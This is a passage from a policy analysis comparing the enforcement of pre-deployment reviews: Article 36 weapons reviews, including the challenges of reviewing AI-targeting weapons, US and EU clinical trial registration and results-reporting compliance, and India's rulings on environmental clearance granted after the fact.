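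States with established review procedures don't automatically accept suppliers' claims. Britain reviews imported weapons even when the exporting country has already done so. Dutch reviewers never accept a private manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful, but they may accept a foreign government's if that government explains its reasoning or has a good record. They also use manufacturers' technical data, and arrange further tests when they need and can afford them. A buyer could therefore avoid much of the work of a review while still doing one.

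Uncertainty about what counts as a new weapon does less to explain why some states have no review procedure, since a state that develops a missile knows it has a new weapon. It has more effect on what gets reviewed in states that do conduct reviews. Britain reviews gunsights, data links and software that processes information about targets. The US Army's definition, as Boulanin and Verbruggen report it, covers only components that directly injure people or damage property, and American policy does not specifically require a review of new methods of warfare. The two countries' rules could therefore require different numbers of reviews for identical equipment.

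The war in Ukraine has made the question harder. Ukrainian soldiers have fitted commercial drones with grenades, adding 3D-printed fins or packing the explosive into plastic fishing-bait containers. The Lieber Institute's article argues that an off-the-shelf drone is not a weapon when an army buys it but may become part of one when a soldier attaches a grenade. Ukraine is a party to the protocol, so a review may be due then. But the drone is already at the front, far from the ministry's lawyers, and units have shared new designs in chat groups with little oversight.

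The US Army would require a new review whenever a change means a weapon is no longer the system its lawyers approved. According to the Lieber Institute's article, a ban on unauthorised changes is impractical for most states at war. It suggests that legal advisers in the field decide which changes are big enough to send to the ministry. The number of reviews a state must do would then depend on many small judgments made during combat, and outsiders could not work out that number afterwards.

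### Why the United States reviews weapons anyway

The United States has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. It regards them as good practice but denies that international law requires it to do them. It therefore has some reason other than enforcement to carry them out.

Part of the answer is that the American duty is an order, though not a treaty obligation. Defence Department policy requires the heads of the army, navy and air force to ensure that an authorised lawyer reviews each weapon they intend to acquire. An official who ignores the policy is disobeying a superior, which is a more immediate problem than breaching a treaty that nobody polices. Other states have also built the review into purchasing. Switzerland cannot make a final decision to buy a weapon until its lawyers have confirmed that the weapon is lawful. In Norway,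 the papers sent to the ministry for approval must show that someone has assessed the legal questions, unless the purchase obviously falls outside Article 36. But a government that sets up such a check can also override it. Norway's defence minister, for example, may overrule the reviewers' advice.

A military also has selfish reasons to want to know whether a weapon is legal. The British ministry notes that an early warning from its lawyers can keep it from wasting significant resources on a weapon it could never use. Some states ask their reviewers to consider how the law is likely to change, so that they don't buy weapons a treaty will soon ban. Reviews can also reassure allies and the commanders who have to use the weapons. But some governments have argued that legal reviews might harm their arms exports.

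The dates in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey suggest that the treaty has had some effect, though often a slow one. Sweden and the United States set up their systems in 1974, before states adopted the protocol in 1977. The Netherlands followed in 1978, and Britain introduced its formal system when it ratified in 1998. Norway's first committee dates from 1994 and Belgium's from 2002. Germany ratified in 1991 and reviewed weapons in a different format before creating its permanent review group in 2015.

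This evidence comes from states that volunteered to answer questions about their procedures, and governments that are proud of their procedures are more likely to reply. It also covers rules more than conduct. The United States shows that a state will require reviews of itself without a treaty, but not that it always carries them out, because nobody outside the Pentagon has checked how many American weapons went into service without a review.

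### Whether every state is bound

If the duty to review weapons were part of customary law, it would bind the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the 17 other states that Jevglevskaja lists as outside the protocol. The ICRC says in its 2006 guide that the duty arguably does bind them, because states may not use unlawful weapons, and a state that takes this seriously has to find out whether its weapons are lawful. The ICRC also derives the duty from the Geneva Conventions themselves, which require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war.

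The case against a customary duty rests on what states do. A custom requires widespread and consistent practice by states that believe they are legally obliged to act that way. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, its parties' conduct is poor evidence of custom because they may only be complying with the treaty, so the conduct of states outside it carries more weight. Only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons without being parties to the treaty that requires reviews. The United States expressly rejects a customary duty, and Israel recommends reviews but does not call them obligatory. Jevglevskaja's *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* found no uniform practice among states.

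Buchan takes a position in between. He thinks the duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires every state to review a weapon before using it. But he considers this requirement narrower than Article 36, because states would not have to review the weapon during research or development and would have to check it only against the law of war.

Widespread neglect of reviews by the treaty's parties weakens the evidence that a customary duty exists, which helps states outside the treaty argue that they have no duty to conduct them. Whether the customary duty exists makes almost no difference to the share of bound states with known review procedures. If all 196 states were bound, the 20 with known procedures would still be about 10%.

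### What AI adds to the cost

An ordinary shell behaves much the same wherever it lands, so a reviewer can learn a lot from a limited number of firings. A weapon that uses AI to identify targets may perform well on a test range and badly in an unfamiliar city. For example, testing such a weapon in four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, by day and by night, would involve 24 combinations, or 2,400 trials if each were tested 100 times. If the software changed, the military might have to repeat them. Boulanin warned in 2015 that testing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, would take significant technical and financial resources, and recommended that states share methods to reduce the expense.

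Good test results may not settle the legal question either. Buchan points out that developers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, behaves as it does. A reviewer who sees that a system has distinguished soldiers from civilians in every trial may not know whether it will keep doing so. The system may have learned from incomplete or biased data, and an enemy may try to fool it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport. Buchan suggests that if the engineers cannot satisfy the reviewers on these points, the reviewers may have to limit the system to defence or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, they may have to reject the weapon.

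Some systems also continue to learn after they enter service, so states have to decide when a system has changed enough to count as new. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change, such as when software built to defend a state's own networks gains the ability to attack an enemy's. His rule would take less work, but someone has to notice the change, and a learning system might change without an engineer deciding that it should. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after their first approval.

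Some governments have begun to adjust. Britain has accepted that it will need to adapt its Article 36 process for AI and that weapons may need retesting when their operating environment changes, according to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars. A 2012 US directive required some autonomous weapons to get approval from three senior defence officials before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the legal review. Both countries already had lawyers and procedures for these reviews, whereas a state that has never reviewed even a rifle would have to start with AI weapons, which are much harder to review.

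Even specialists who favour reviews doubt that they are enough. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) calls them "essential but insufficient". In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, Goussac welcomed the renewed interest in reviews as a safety net but argued that they could not replace internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons, and that too few states had a standing procedure (ICRC, 2019). The campaign group Article 36 objects that reviews leave the decision to the states considering acquiring these weapons. Other governments would have no formal way to object and might not know that a review was taking place.

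## What happens when a deadline is missed: clinical trial registration and results

Clinical trials are much easier to check than weapons reviews. Anyone can open ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry started by the US government in 2000, and see when a trial began, when it ended and whether its sponsor has posted the results. American law sets deadlines for registering trials and posting results, and allows large fines for missing them. Yet public records and the possibility of large fines have not been enough to make sponsors comply consistently.

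### One duty before the trial and one after it

Sponsors have to register trials early because unfavourable results often go unpublished. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug that does not work, and two of them look promising by luck. If it publishes only those two, doctors will think the drug works. If the company had to register all ten publicly at the start, doctors could at least see that the results of the other eight were missing.

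American law requires the sponsor of a trial to register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must also generally submit a summary of the results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers examine the last patient for the trial's main outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) set out both requirements in a reply to a petition from campaigners. Sponsors can ask for more time to submit results, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

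Of the two duties, only registration is a pre-deployment review, and even that has a three-week grace period. Results are due after the trial, but the duty to report them is still useful evidence about enforcement, because the same agency enforces both duties with the same fines and researchers have counted the missed deadlines.

Both duties apply to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) lists the main exemptions, including phase 1 drug trials (usually small, early tests of safety), feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. The sponsor may hand these duties to the trial's lead investigator.

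### A rule that journals enforced

The first American registration law, passed in 1997, covered only trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* cites an FDA check of May to July 2004, which found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had registered 95% of the trials it funded that needed registering. Drug companies had registered 66% of theirs.

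That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that, from 1 July 2005, its member journals would not consider a paper about a new trial unless the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The committee had only 12 member journals, but ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* (2007) reported that many others had adopted the rule.

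| Date | Trials in ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2005 | 13,153 |
| 11 October 2005 | 22,714 |
| Mid-May 2006 | About 29,700 |
| April 2007 | Over 40,000 |

The registry grew by 73% in under five months. In *A Question of Quality*, Ganguli reported that registrations rose most steeply at universities before the deadline. Some of the growth was a backlog, since the editors had told researchers to register trials already running. But eight months after the deadline, weekly registrations were still four times their earlier level, according to *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* (2006).

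Nobody knows how many trials the journals' rule required to be registered, so these figures can't show what share complied. The timing is still good evidence that the rule caused the surge, which came just as the editors' deadline passed and two years before Congress widened the legal duty.

The rule is easy for an editor to enforce, since she only has to look up the trial's registration date and can turn down a paper without proving anything to a judge. A company that might want to publish has to register at the start, before it knows how the trial will turn out, so the trial is already on the public record if the results disappoint.

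Journals still publish some trials that were not registered on time. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them (64%) before they started, yet 750 led to journal articles. Even if all 698 were published, at least 52 of the published trials must have been registered late or not at all. Some of the journals that published them may never have adopted the registration rule.

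### The first counts under the 2007 law

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) created the current duties to register clinical trials and report their results. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined how sponsors had responded. The study used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, to find trials that the law very probably covered. The algorithm found 13,327 that had finished or stopped early between 2008 and 2012, according to the medical news service MDedge.

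Sponsors had reported results for 13.4% of these trials within 12 months and for 38.3% by late September 2013. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015) gives on-time rates of 17% for industry, 8.1% for the NIH, and 5.7% for other government bodies and universities.

However, these rates counted some trials that did not have to report results. Anderson and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and estimated that 45% of the industry-funded trials were exempt, compared with 6% of those the NIH funded and 9% of the rest. If every industry-funded trial that reported on time was required to report, excluding the exempt trials would raise the industry rate from 17% to about 31%. The same correction would barely change the other two rates. The raw figures therefore understated both companies' compliance and their lead over universities and the government.

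The law itself was part of the difficulty, because for ten years after it passed, people disagreed about which trials it covered. The government settled most of these arguments with a detailed regulation, the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017.

### Counting every missed deadline

The Final Rule tied coverage to specific fields in the registry, so DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could write a program to identify the covered trials (*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). The registry held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019. The researchers excluded those the law did not cover (93% of the total), those not yet due to report, and 666 whose sponsors had permission to report late, which left 4,209 trials with results due.

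Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. They had reported late for another 964 and had submitted nothing for the remaining 1,523. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

These figures are firmer than anything available for hiring audits or weapons. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials when missing data left it unclear whether they were due to report. The law also makes each sponsor responsible for the accuracy of its own registry entry, so a sponsor whose trial only looks overdue because of a wrong date has still broken the rules. A New York employer can decide privately that its software is exempt, but a sponsor that wanted to escape the reporting duty this way would usually have to put false information about its trial on a public website. However, the registry does not disclose whether a trial belongs to an application for a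 new drug or device, which sometimes determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues excluded those trials too.

DeVito and Goldacre's follow-up study, *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, used data from January 2021 to compare compliance with several duties under the same law and found very different rates.

| Duty | Trials it applied to | Share that complied |
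|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Check the registry entry every year | 16,709 | 75.6% |
| Request a delay before the results are due | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Report results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5% |
| Attach the trial's protocol and analysis plan to posted results | 5,449 | 99.1% |

The first figure, 88.4%, is probably too high. DeVito and Goldacre took their list of trials from the registry, so they measured the share of *registered* trials that were registered on time, which leaves out any trial that was never registered. The typical delay for trials registered late was 111 days, by which time a sponsor might already have seen some patients' results.

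Even so, sponsors clearly register trials more reliably than they report results. Registration presumably takes less work, since it describes a plan and needs no analysis. Journals also require registration, whereas the ICMJE's 2005 rule did not require anyone to post results. And sponsors register before they know whether the results will embarrass them. The data cannot show which of these explanations is right, because registration and reporting differ in all three ways at once.

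The 99.1% in the last row has a simpler explanation. DeVito and Goldacre counted only results that had passed the registry's quality checks, and staff can presumably send a submission back if a document is missing. Of the 3,414 overdue trials without results, only 107 had any of these documents online.

The 40% rate might have been even lower without the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers British universities' trials on the American registry as of October 2020. Almost none of the overdue trials fell under FDAAA, and no British or European law required summary results for the others. About 90% of the trials had no results on the registry, and only 1.6% had met the World Health Organization's standard for timely reporting. The comparison is rough, because British universities may have published their findings elsewhere and seen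 no need to post them on an American website. Still, the difference between 1.6% and 40% is large enough to suggest that many sponsors obey the American law, even though the FDA had never formally found anyone in breach of it until 2021.

### Companies, universities and the government's own trials

Long and Fox, two employees of the communications company Envision Pharma, give the most detailed breakdown by type of sponsor in their poster *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial Reporting Compliance*. They counted 13,914 trials due to report by September 2022. The percentages below are calculated from their totals.

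| Sponsor | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5,889 | 49% | 73% |
| NIH | 405 | 45% | 97% |
| Other US government bodies | 179 | 21% | 52% |
| Universities, individuals and community organisations | 7,441 | 36% | 73% |

Companies are the most likely to report results on time, but over a longer period their reporting rate is no better than that of universities. DeVito and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2019. Companies rushed to submit results as the deadline approached, but if a company missed it, its trial was more likely to stay unreported than a university's or an agency's. The NIH eventually reports results for nearly all its trials, usually late.

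A sponsor's size matters more than whether it is a company. In the 2021 data, sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials reported 19.4% of their results on time, while those with 988 or more reported 66.5%. DeVito and colleagues had also found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after allowing for differences such as size and the type of trial. They suggest that experience and internal procedures help. A large drug company runs trials constantly and can assign someone to track deadlines, while a hospital doctor running her only trial may have changed jobs by the time the results are due.

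Sponsor size had much less effect on registration. The smallest sponsors registered 86.1% of their trials on time, and the largest 93.1%. Companies registered 91.9% on time, and other sponsors 85.9%. Almost all sponsors seem able to meet a requirement that takes little effort and that journals check.

Federal agencies helped write these rules, yet in 2019 they had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4%. That is evidence against the theory that sponsors miss deadlines because they don't take the law seriously. The FDA had also put little pressure on these agencies. Craven (2021) reported in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* that Ramachandran, a researcher at the Yale School of Medicine, and her colleagues obtained the FDA's warning letters up to April 2021 through a freedom of information request and found none to a federal agency. Officials may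 have dealt with each other privately, but the request turned up no record of it.

### Large fines that nobody has paid

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for each trial, adjusted for inflation. By 2025 the maximum had reached $14,724, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. A year of fines at that rate would come to about $5.4 million for one trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, and Long and Fox put the total at more than $45 billion by March 2023.

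Before the FDA can impose the daily fines, it has to send the sponsor a "pre-notice", a letter that describes a possible violation, and look at the trial again after 30 days. If the sponsor still has not complied, the agency can issue and publish a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. The fines become available only if the sponsor misses that second deadline. Swann notes in *ClinicalTrials.gov*, a set of slides for the FDA, that the agency can also seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single case, and that funders can restrict or withdraw grants.

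A sponsor can therefore miss the deadline, submit its results only if a letter arrives, and still avoid daily fines. The billions in theoretical penalties would overstate a late sponsor's risk even if the FDA enforced the law vigorously.

The FDA sent 58 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2021, in one wave in 2013 and 2014 and another from 2020. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports a total of 232 by April 2026. The FDA issued its first Notice of Noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, which had ignored a pre-notice for nine months. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices listed eight notices and no fines. The expected penalty, which is the size of a sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it, has therefore been close to zero.

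In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored its formal notices. The FDA refused both requests, saying its goal was voluntary compliance and it had to balance this work against other programmes, such as evaluating inspection reports. To impose a fine, it would have to gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing, after which the sponsor could appeal twice. The agency also said no software could reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff had to check confidential documents by hand.

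That last reason can hold even though DeVito and colleagues' program did this sorting, because fining a sponsor requires more certainty than estimating a rate. A few misclassified trials would hardly change a rate based on 4,209 trials, but the FDA would lose a case if it tried to fine a sponsor whose trial turned out to be exempt. The argument is much weaker for pre-notices, in which the FDA only raises a possible violation and invites the sponsor to respond.

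The FDA also said it had conducted more than 430 inspections since 2017 and found few violations of the registry rules. More than half of all results were late over the same period, so probably either the inspected sponsors were unusual or inspectors did not count lapses that sponsors quickly fixed. The agency says that sponsors resolve most potential violations without a letter. Inspections and complaints together led to fewer than 5% of its pre-notices. The rest came mainly from searching data in the registry and in the FDA's own systems. New York's consumer department cannot do a similar search because it has no list of employers that use hiring software.

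The petition did achieve one thing. In December 2023 the FDA published all its earlier pre-notices and promised to add new ones every quarter.

### What letters and public trackers have changed

Sponsors that receive a letter usually act on it. Ramachandran and her colleagues found that the median time to submission was 22 days after the 57 pre-notices about missing results. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) reports over 90% compliance after those letters and even faster responses to formal notices. Curtin and Wiltshire work for the group that petitioned the FDA, but the agency agrees that pre-notices are very effective.

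The median of 22 days also suggests that many of these sponsors could have reported much earlier. Some had probably finished the analysis but not uploaded it.

The letters have had much less effect on sponsors that did not receive one. Long and Fox compared the share of trials in compliance before and after the first formal notice in April 2021 and found that it rose from 40.7% to 42.3%. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many trials, but it is tiny, and the pandemic disrupted research in the same period. Their yearly figures also show no lasting gain, with compliance at 40.9% in 2021 and 37.5% in 2022. Sponsors that had read about the notice to Acceleron could also have worked out that they were very unlikely to get one.

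Public trackers are meant to put pressure on sponsors without relying on the FDA. DeVito and colleagues built a website that lists every overdue trial by name, ranks the sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science was still updating the site, now titled *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, in November 2026. Nobody seems to have isolated its effect. On-time reporting has stayed near 40% for most of the site's life, so any effect on punctuality must be small, although the tracker may have encouraged sponsors to report overdue results from old trials.

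Funders can withhold money, which gives them more leverage than a website has. In August 2022 federal auditors concluded that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it ran or funded met the reporting rules. The NIH has since sent over 300 letters about potential noncompliance to institutions that hold its grants, according to the survey of academic centres. A university that depends on NIH money has good reason to take such a letter seriously, but no one has published a count of how much reporting has improved as a result.

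### The reminders of 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not cleared the registry's quality checks. In its announcement, FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results at all. The agency sent far more messages that day than it had sent pre-notices in 13 years. It could do so because it was reminding recipients of the requirement without accusing them of a violation.

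The FDA's figure implies that sponsors had reported about 70% of results at some point, but it does not show how many they reported on time. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined.

| Date of count | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
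|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 (Anderson and colleagues) | 13,327, some of them exempt | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| January 2021 (DeVito and Goldacre) | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| September 2022 (Long and Fox) | 13,914 | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| 2026 (FDA) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 70.4% |

The share of results reported at any time rose by about ten points between 2019 and 2022, partly because the oldest trials had had longer to report. The on-time rate hardly moved. Its large improvement came earlier, between the first two rows, and the exempt trials that Anderson and colleagues included cannot explain all of it. Even their highest possible rate for companies, about 31%, is well below the 45% that DeVito and Goldacre found in 2021. Clearer rules may have done more for on-time reporting than any later enforcement, although sponsors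 also had several more years to get used to the law.

Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for hiding bad results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think deliberate concealment explains only a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors more often miss deadlines, lose staff or fail to make anyone responsible, and some no longer exist. The FDA has closed cases because the company was defunct.

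Most of the evidence supports the lawyers. Small sponsors do far worse than large ones, and there is no obvious reason they would have more to hide. Many late results are also only slightly late. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025), a study of trials for an aggressive brain cancer, found that sponsors reported 13% of results within 12 months, another 35% in the following year, many of them just after the deadline, and 82.7% in total within five years. A company that wanted to hide a failed trial would not publish the results 14 months after it ended. Concealment is more plausible for results that never appear, especially since companies that miss the deadline are slower than other sponsors to report afterwards.

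Since the reminders, the FDA has continued to send individual letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) describes two from October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. The letter to Duchesnay refers to "potential noncompliance", so it belongs to the first stage of the process, well short of a fine.

### Europe's newer deadlines

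The European Union also requires sponsors of phase II to IV drug trials to post two summaries of their results in an official database, one for scientists and one for the public. The deadline is 12 months after the end of a trial in adults and six months after the end of one in children, according to a letter from Health Action International (2026) urging regulators to act on missing results.

Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the first study of how sponsors have responded, which found that fewer than half of the trials that had to post results had fully complied on time. Some sponsors had uploaded nothing. Others had posted a scientific summary without a public version, blacked out the data, or submitted a document saying that they were still analysing the results. A program that only checked whether a file existed would have counted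 those last documents as reports. The American studies have a similar limit, because they measured whether sponsors had submitted results but not the quality of those results.

The European Medicines Agency told the campaign group TranspariMED that a sponsor whose results are missing has not met its legal obligation, and promised better guidance and monitoring. In a separate reply to the health groups, EMA and the national regulators said they were planning a campaign aimed at sponsors and might reuse measures that had increased reporting in an older European database.

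Similar prompting has had encouraging results in Europe. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* reported that medicines regulators in six European countries had begun contacting sponsors about missing results. TranspariMED called their efforts "remarkably successful", while four other national agencies appeared to be doing little or nothing. This is a campaigner's judgment rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits what happened after the FDA's pre-notices. Many sponsors will report results when an official asks about a particular trial, and registration lets regulators know which trials to ask about.

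## Whether a project can start without its review: environmental impact assessment

A clinical trial's results are as informative after 14 months as after 12, but an environmental impact assessment loses most of its value if it comes late, because it is meant to influence a project before it is built. Many countries therefore forbid construction until an authority has approved the project. India has had such a rule since 1994, but developers have often started building without the required review, and the government has repeatedly offered them approval after the fact.

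### From screening to approval

India's current rule is a regulation, called a notification, that the environment ministry issued in 2006 under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986. It lists the kinds of project that need environmental clearance. A developer may secure the site before it has clearance but may not prepare the land or build. The central government decides on the projects with the largest potential impacts (Category A), and an authority in each state decides on the rest (Category B).

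Suppose a company wants to open a quarry in Category B. If screening shows that the quarry needs an impact study, state experts set the questions the study must answer, called its terms of reference. They have 60 days to do this, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Environmental Clearance and Post Clearance Monitoring* (2016). Once the company has a draft report, people who live nearby can raise objections. A committee then weighs the likely damage, the objections and the proposed safeguards, and recommends whether to grant clearance, usually with conditions.

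All these steps are designed for a quarry that does not exist yet. The committee can still prefer another site, and villagers can still get the access road moved. After the digging starts, a study can measure the damage and recommend repairs, but it can no longer prevent it. In a 2020 ruling on three chemical and drug factories in Gujarat, India's Supreme Court said that a factory without clearance also operates without the conditions that clearance would have imposed (Mongabay-India, 2020). If the authorities eventually refuse clearance, the court said, the harm may be irreparable.

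Legally, a project can't start without clearance. But a company can still start digging without a clearance letter, whereas researchers can't publish in a journal that rejects them. The rule works only if somebody stops the work or withholds something else the project needs.

### Deadlines that kept moving

Under the 1994 rules, the ministry repeatedly extended the deadline for getting clearance. In May 2002 it offered what Mongabay-India describes as a "last and final opportunity" for projects that had missed it. The 2006 notification added the word "prior" in many places to make clear that clearance had to come before work started. Even so, the ministry issued memoranda in 2010, 2012 and 2013 explaining how projects that had started without clearance could still get it.

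*From Prior to Post*, a working paper for the Centre for Policy Research, an Indian think tank, describes some safeguards in those memoranda (Dinesh and Kohli 2017). A company had to promise in writing not to repeat the violation, and the state government had to start legal action against the company. In 2014 the Jharkhand High Court struck down both conditions, partly because the promise amounted to a confession. A year later the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, annulled the 2012 and 2013 memoranda, warning that repeatedly condoning violations would encourage more of them. The magazine Down To Earth reported that many developers had been exploiting the memoranda.

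In March 2017 the ministry tried again with a formal notification. Projects already in violation on that date had six months to apply for after-the-fact approval, and a court order later extended the deadline to 13 April 2018. The government's lawyer assured the Madras High Court that this would "clearly and certainly be only a one-time measure". But in March 2020 the ministry published a draft regulation that would have made such approval permanently available.

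The next scheme grew out of a dispute over a housing project in Pune. In May 2021 the green tribunal found that after-the-fact clearances were "rampant" in the state of Maharashtra and that violators faced no adverse consequences, according to a later order in the case (Goel, 2022, *Tanaji Balasaheb Gambhire vs Chief Secretary-Gom*). The tribunal told the ministry to write a proper procedure for such cases. The ministry responded that July with an office memorandum, an administrative instruction that did not go through the process for making regulations.

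The 2021 memorandum had no closing date. Any project that could have obtained clearance in the first place could apply for it late, even if its developer had broken ground after the 2017 amnesty. The developer had to stop work until it got clearance and plan repairs to the environment. It also had to pay 1% of the project's cost, plus 0.25% of its turnover during the violation if it was already operating. The ministry halved the payment for developers that reported themselves.

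### How many projects started early

Dinesh and Kohli made the best early count, finding 207 applications in the first three months of the 2017 amnesty. Of these, 142 were for mines and 30 were for building projects. Tamil Nadu accounted for 137 of the 207. Other official and press figures are hard to reconcile with theirs.

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2017 | 207 | Applications under the amnesty, of which 137 were from Tamil Nadu |
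| July 2017 | 53 | Mining projects the ministry had identified as violations |
| July 2018 | 51 | Industrial and infrastructure projects in Tamil Nadu registered under the amnesty |
| June 2017 to June 2021 | 112 | Projects that the ministry's expert committee recommended |

The ministry gave the lower house of parliament a figure of 53 mines (Lok Sabha, 2017), far below the 142 mining applications it had received by the previous month. It may have confirmed only some of those applications as violations. In answer to a later parliamentary question, the minister put the number in Tamil Nadu at 51 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, *Environmental Regulations*, 2018). He may have left out quarries, which made up most of that state's applications, but he gave no breakdown.

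Of the 112 projects the committee recommended, 55 received clearance and the rest received terms of reference for an assessment, according to Vision IAS's *Before doors closed, 55 projects benefited from 2017-2021 environmental amnesty* (2025). The projects included coal mines, cement plants and an airport. The Tribune's *100 projects in forests already benefited* also counts over 100, probably largely the same projects.

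None of these figures gives a performance rate. They count developers that came forward, so they leave out those that built without clearance and never applied. They also don't show how many projects obtained clearance on time.

Not every applicant set out to defy the law. In Tamil Nadu, 41 of the 137 applications were for mines that had operated without clearance and came under a January 2016 rule change, which extended the clearance requirement to mines smaller than five hectares. The ministry set no deadline for existing mines to apply. Another nine applicants blamed delays at the state authority. In Haryana, the pollution control board let several formaldehyde factories open because it believed they needed no clearance.

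Other applicants have less of an excuse. Across the country, 34 developers applied for at least two projects each. The coal company Singareni Collieries applied for five after expanding production beyond what its clearances allowed. In 15 of the Tamil Nadu cases, the state authority had already removed the project from its list, and some of those developers acknowledged they had started building too early.

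### Three rulings in 14 months

On 16 May 2025 two Supreme Court judges struck down both the 2017 notification and the 2021 memorandum. They relied on rulings from 2017 and 2020 in which the court had called after-the-fact clearance "alien to environmental jurisprudence", and held that even a one-time exception was illegal. They described the violators as companies, property developers and public bodies that knew the rules and had taken a "conscious risk" (as quoted by the National Green Tribunal). The judges banned similar schemes in future but left the clearances already granted in place.

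Property developers asked the court to reconsider, and on 18 November 2025 a bench of three judges recalled the ruling by two votes to one. Chief Justice Gavai wrote that the earlier bench had overlooked important case law. In the rulings that bench relied on, the court had condemned late clearance but let the businesses continue or resume after paying compensation. Two other decisions had treated the 2017 and 2021 schemes as valid, and Gavai wrote that a two-judge bench that disagreed with them should have referred the question to a larger bench. He also objected that public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees would face demolition. Justice Chandran agreed that the earlier bench had missed relevant cases, but took no position on whether the schemes were lawful.

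Justice Bhuyan, who had sat on the original bench, dissented. He called after-the-fact clearance "an anathema", as Metro Vaartha's *Supreme Court on environmental clearances* reported. He argued that the lenient cases could not change the general rule, because the court had used Article 142 of the constitution, which lets it do "complete justice" in a particular dispute. He also rejected payment for damage as a substitute for precaution. For developers with pending applications, he thought the court could simply clarify one paragraph of the May ruling.

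A new three-judge bench then reheard the whole case and decided it on 29 July 2026. Justice Bagchi's judgment, published in full in Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti v Union of India* (2026), starts from the wording of the 2006 notification and its purpose of preventing harm. The bench held that prior clearance is mandatory. The 1986 Act sets penalties for building without clearance but does not specify what happens to the building, so developers argued that the penalties were the only consequence. The court disagreed because a developer could then pay the penalty and keep the benefit of its violation. Unless a valid exception applies, the consequences include closure, demolition and repair of the damage at the developer's expense.

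However, the court held that the government can create exceptions. Since the clearance rule is a notification, the ministry can amend it with another notification, after publishing a draft and considering objections. Such an amnesty must be narrow and temporary, and it must serve a public interest that outweighs the breach. The developer's financial loss and willingness to pay do not count.

On this basis the bench upheld the 2017 notification. The ministry had followed the procedure for making regulations, limited the amnesty to existing violations and a short window, and put no cap on compensation for environmental damage. The bench struck down the 2021 memorandum because an administrative instruction cannot override a regulation. The memorandum would have failed anyway, because it was open indefinitely to any permissible project and developers could calculate the price in advance, an arrangement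 the court called "pollute and then pay".

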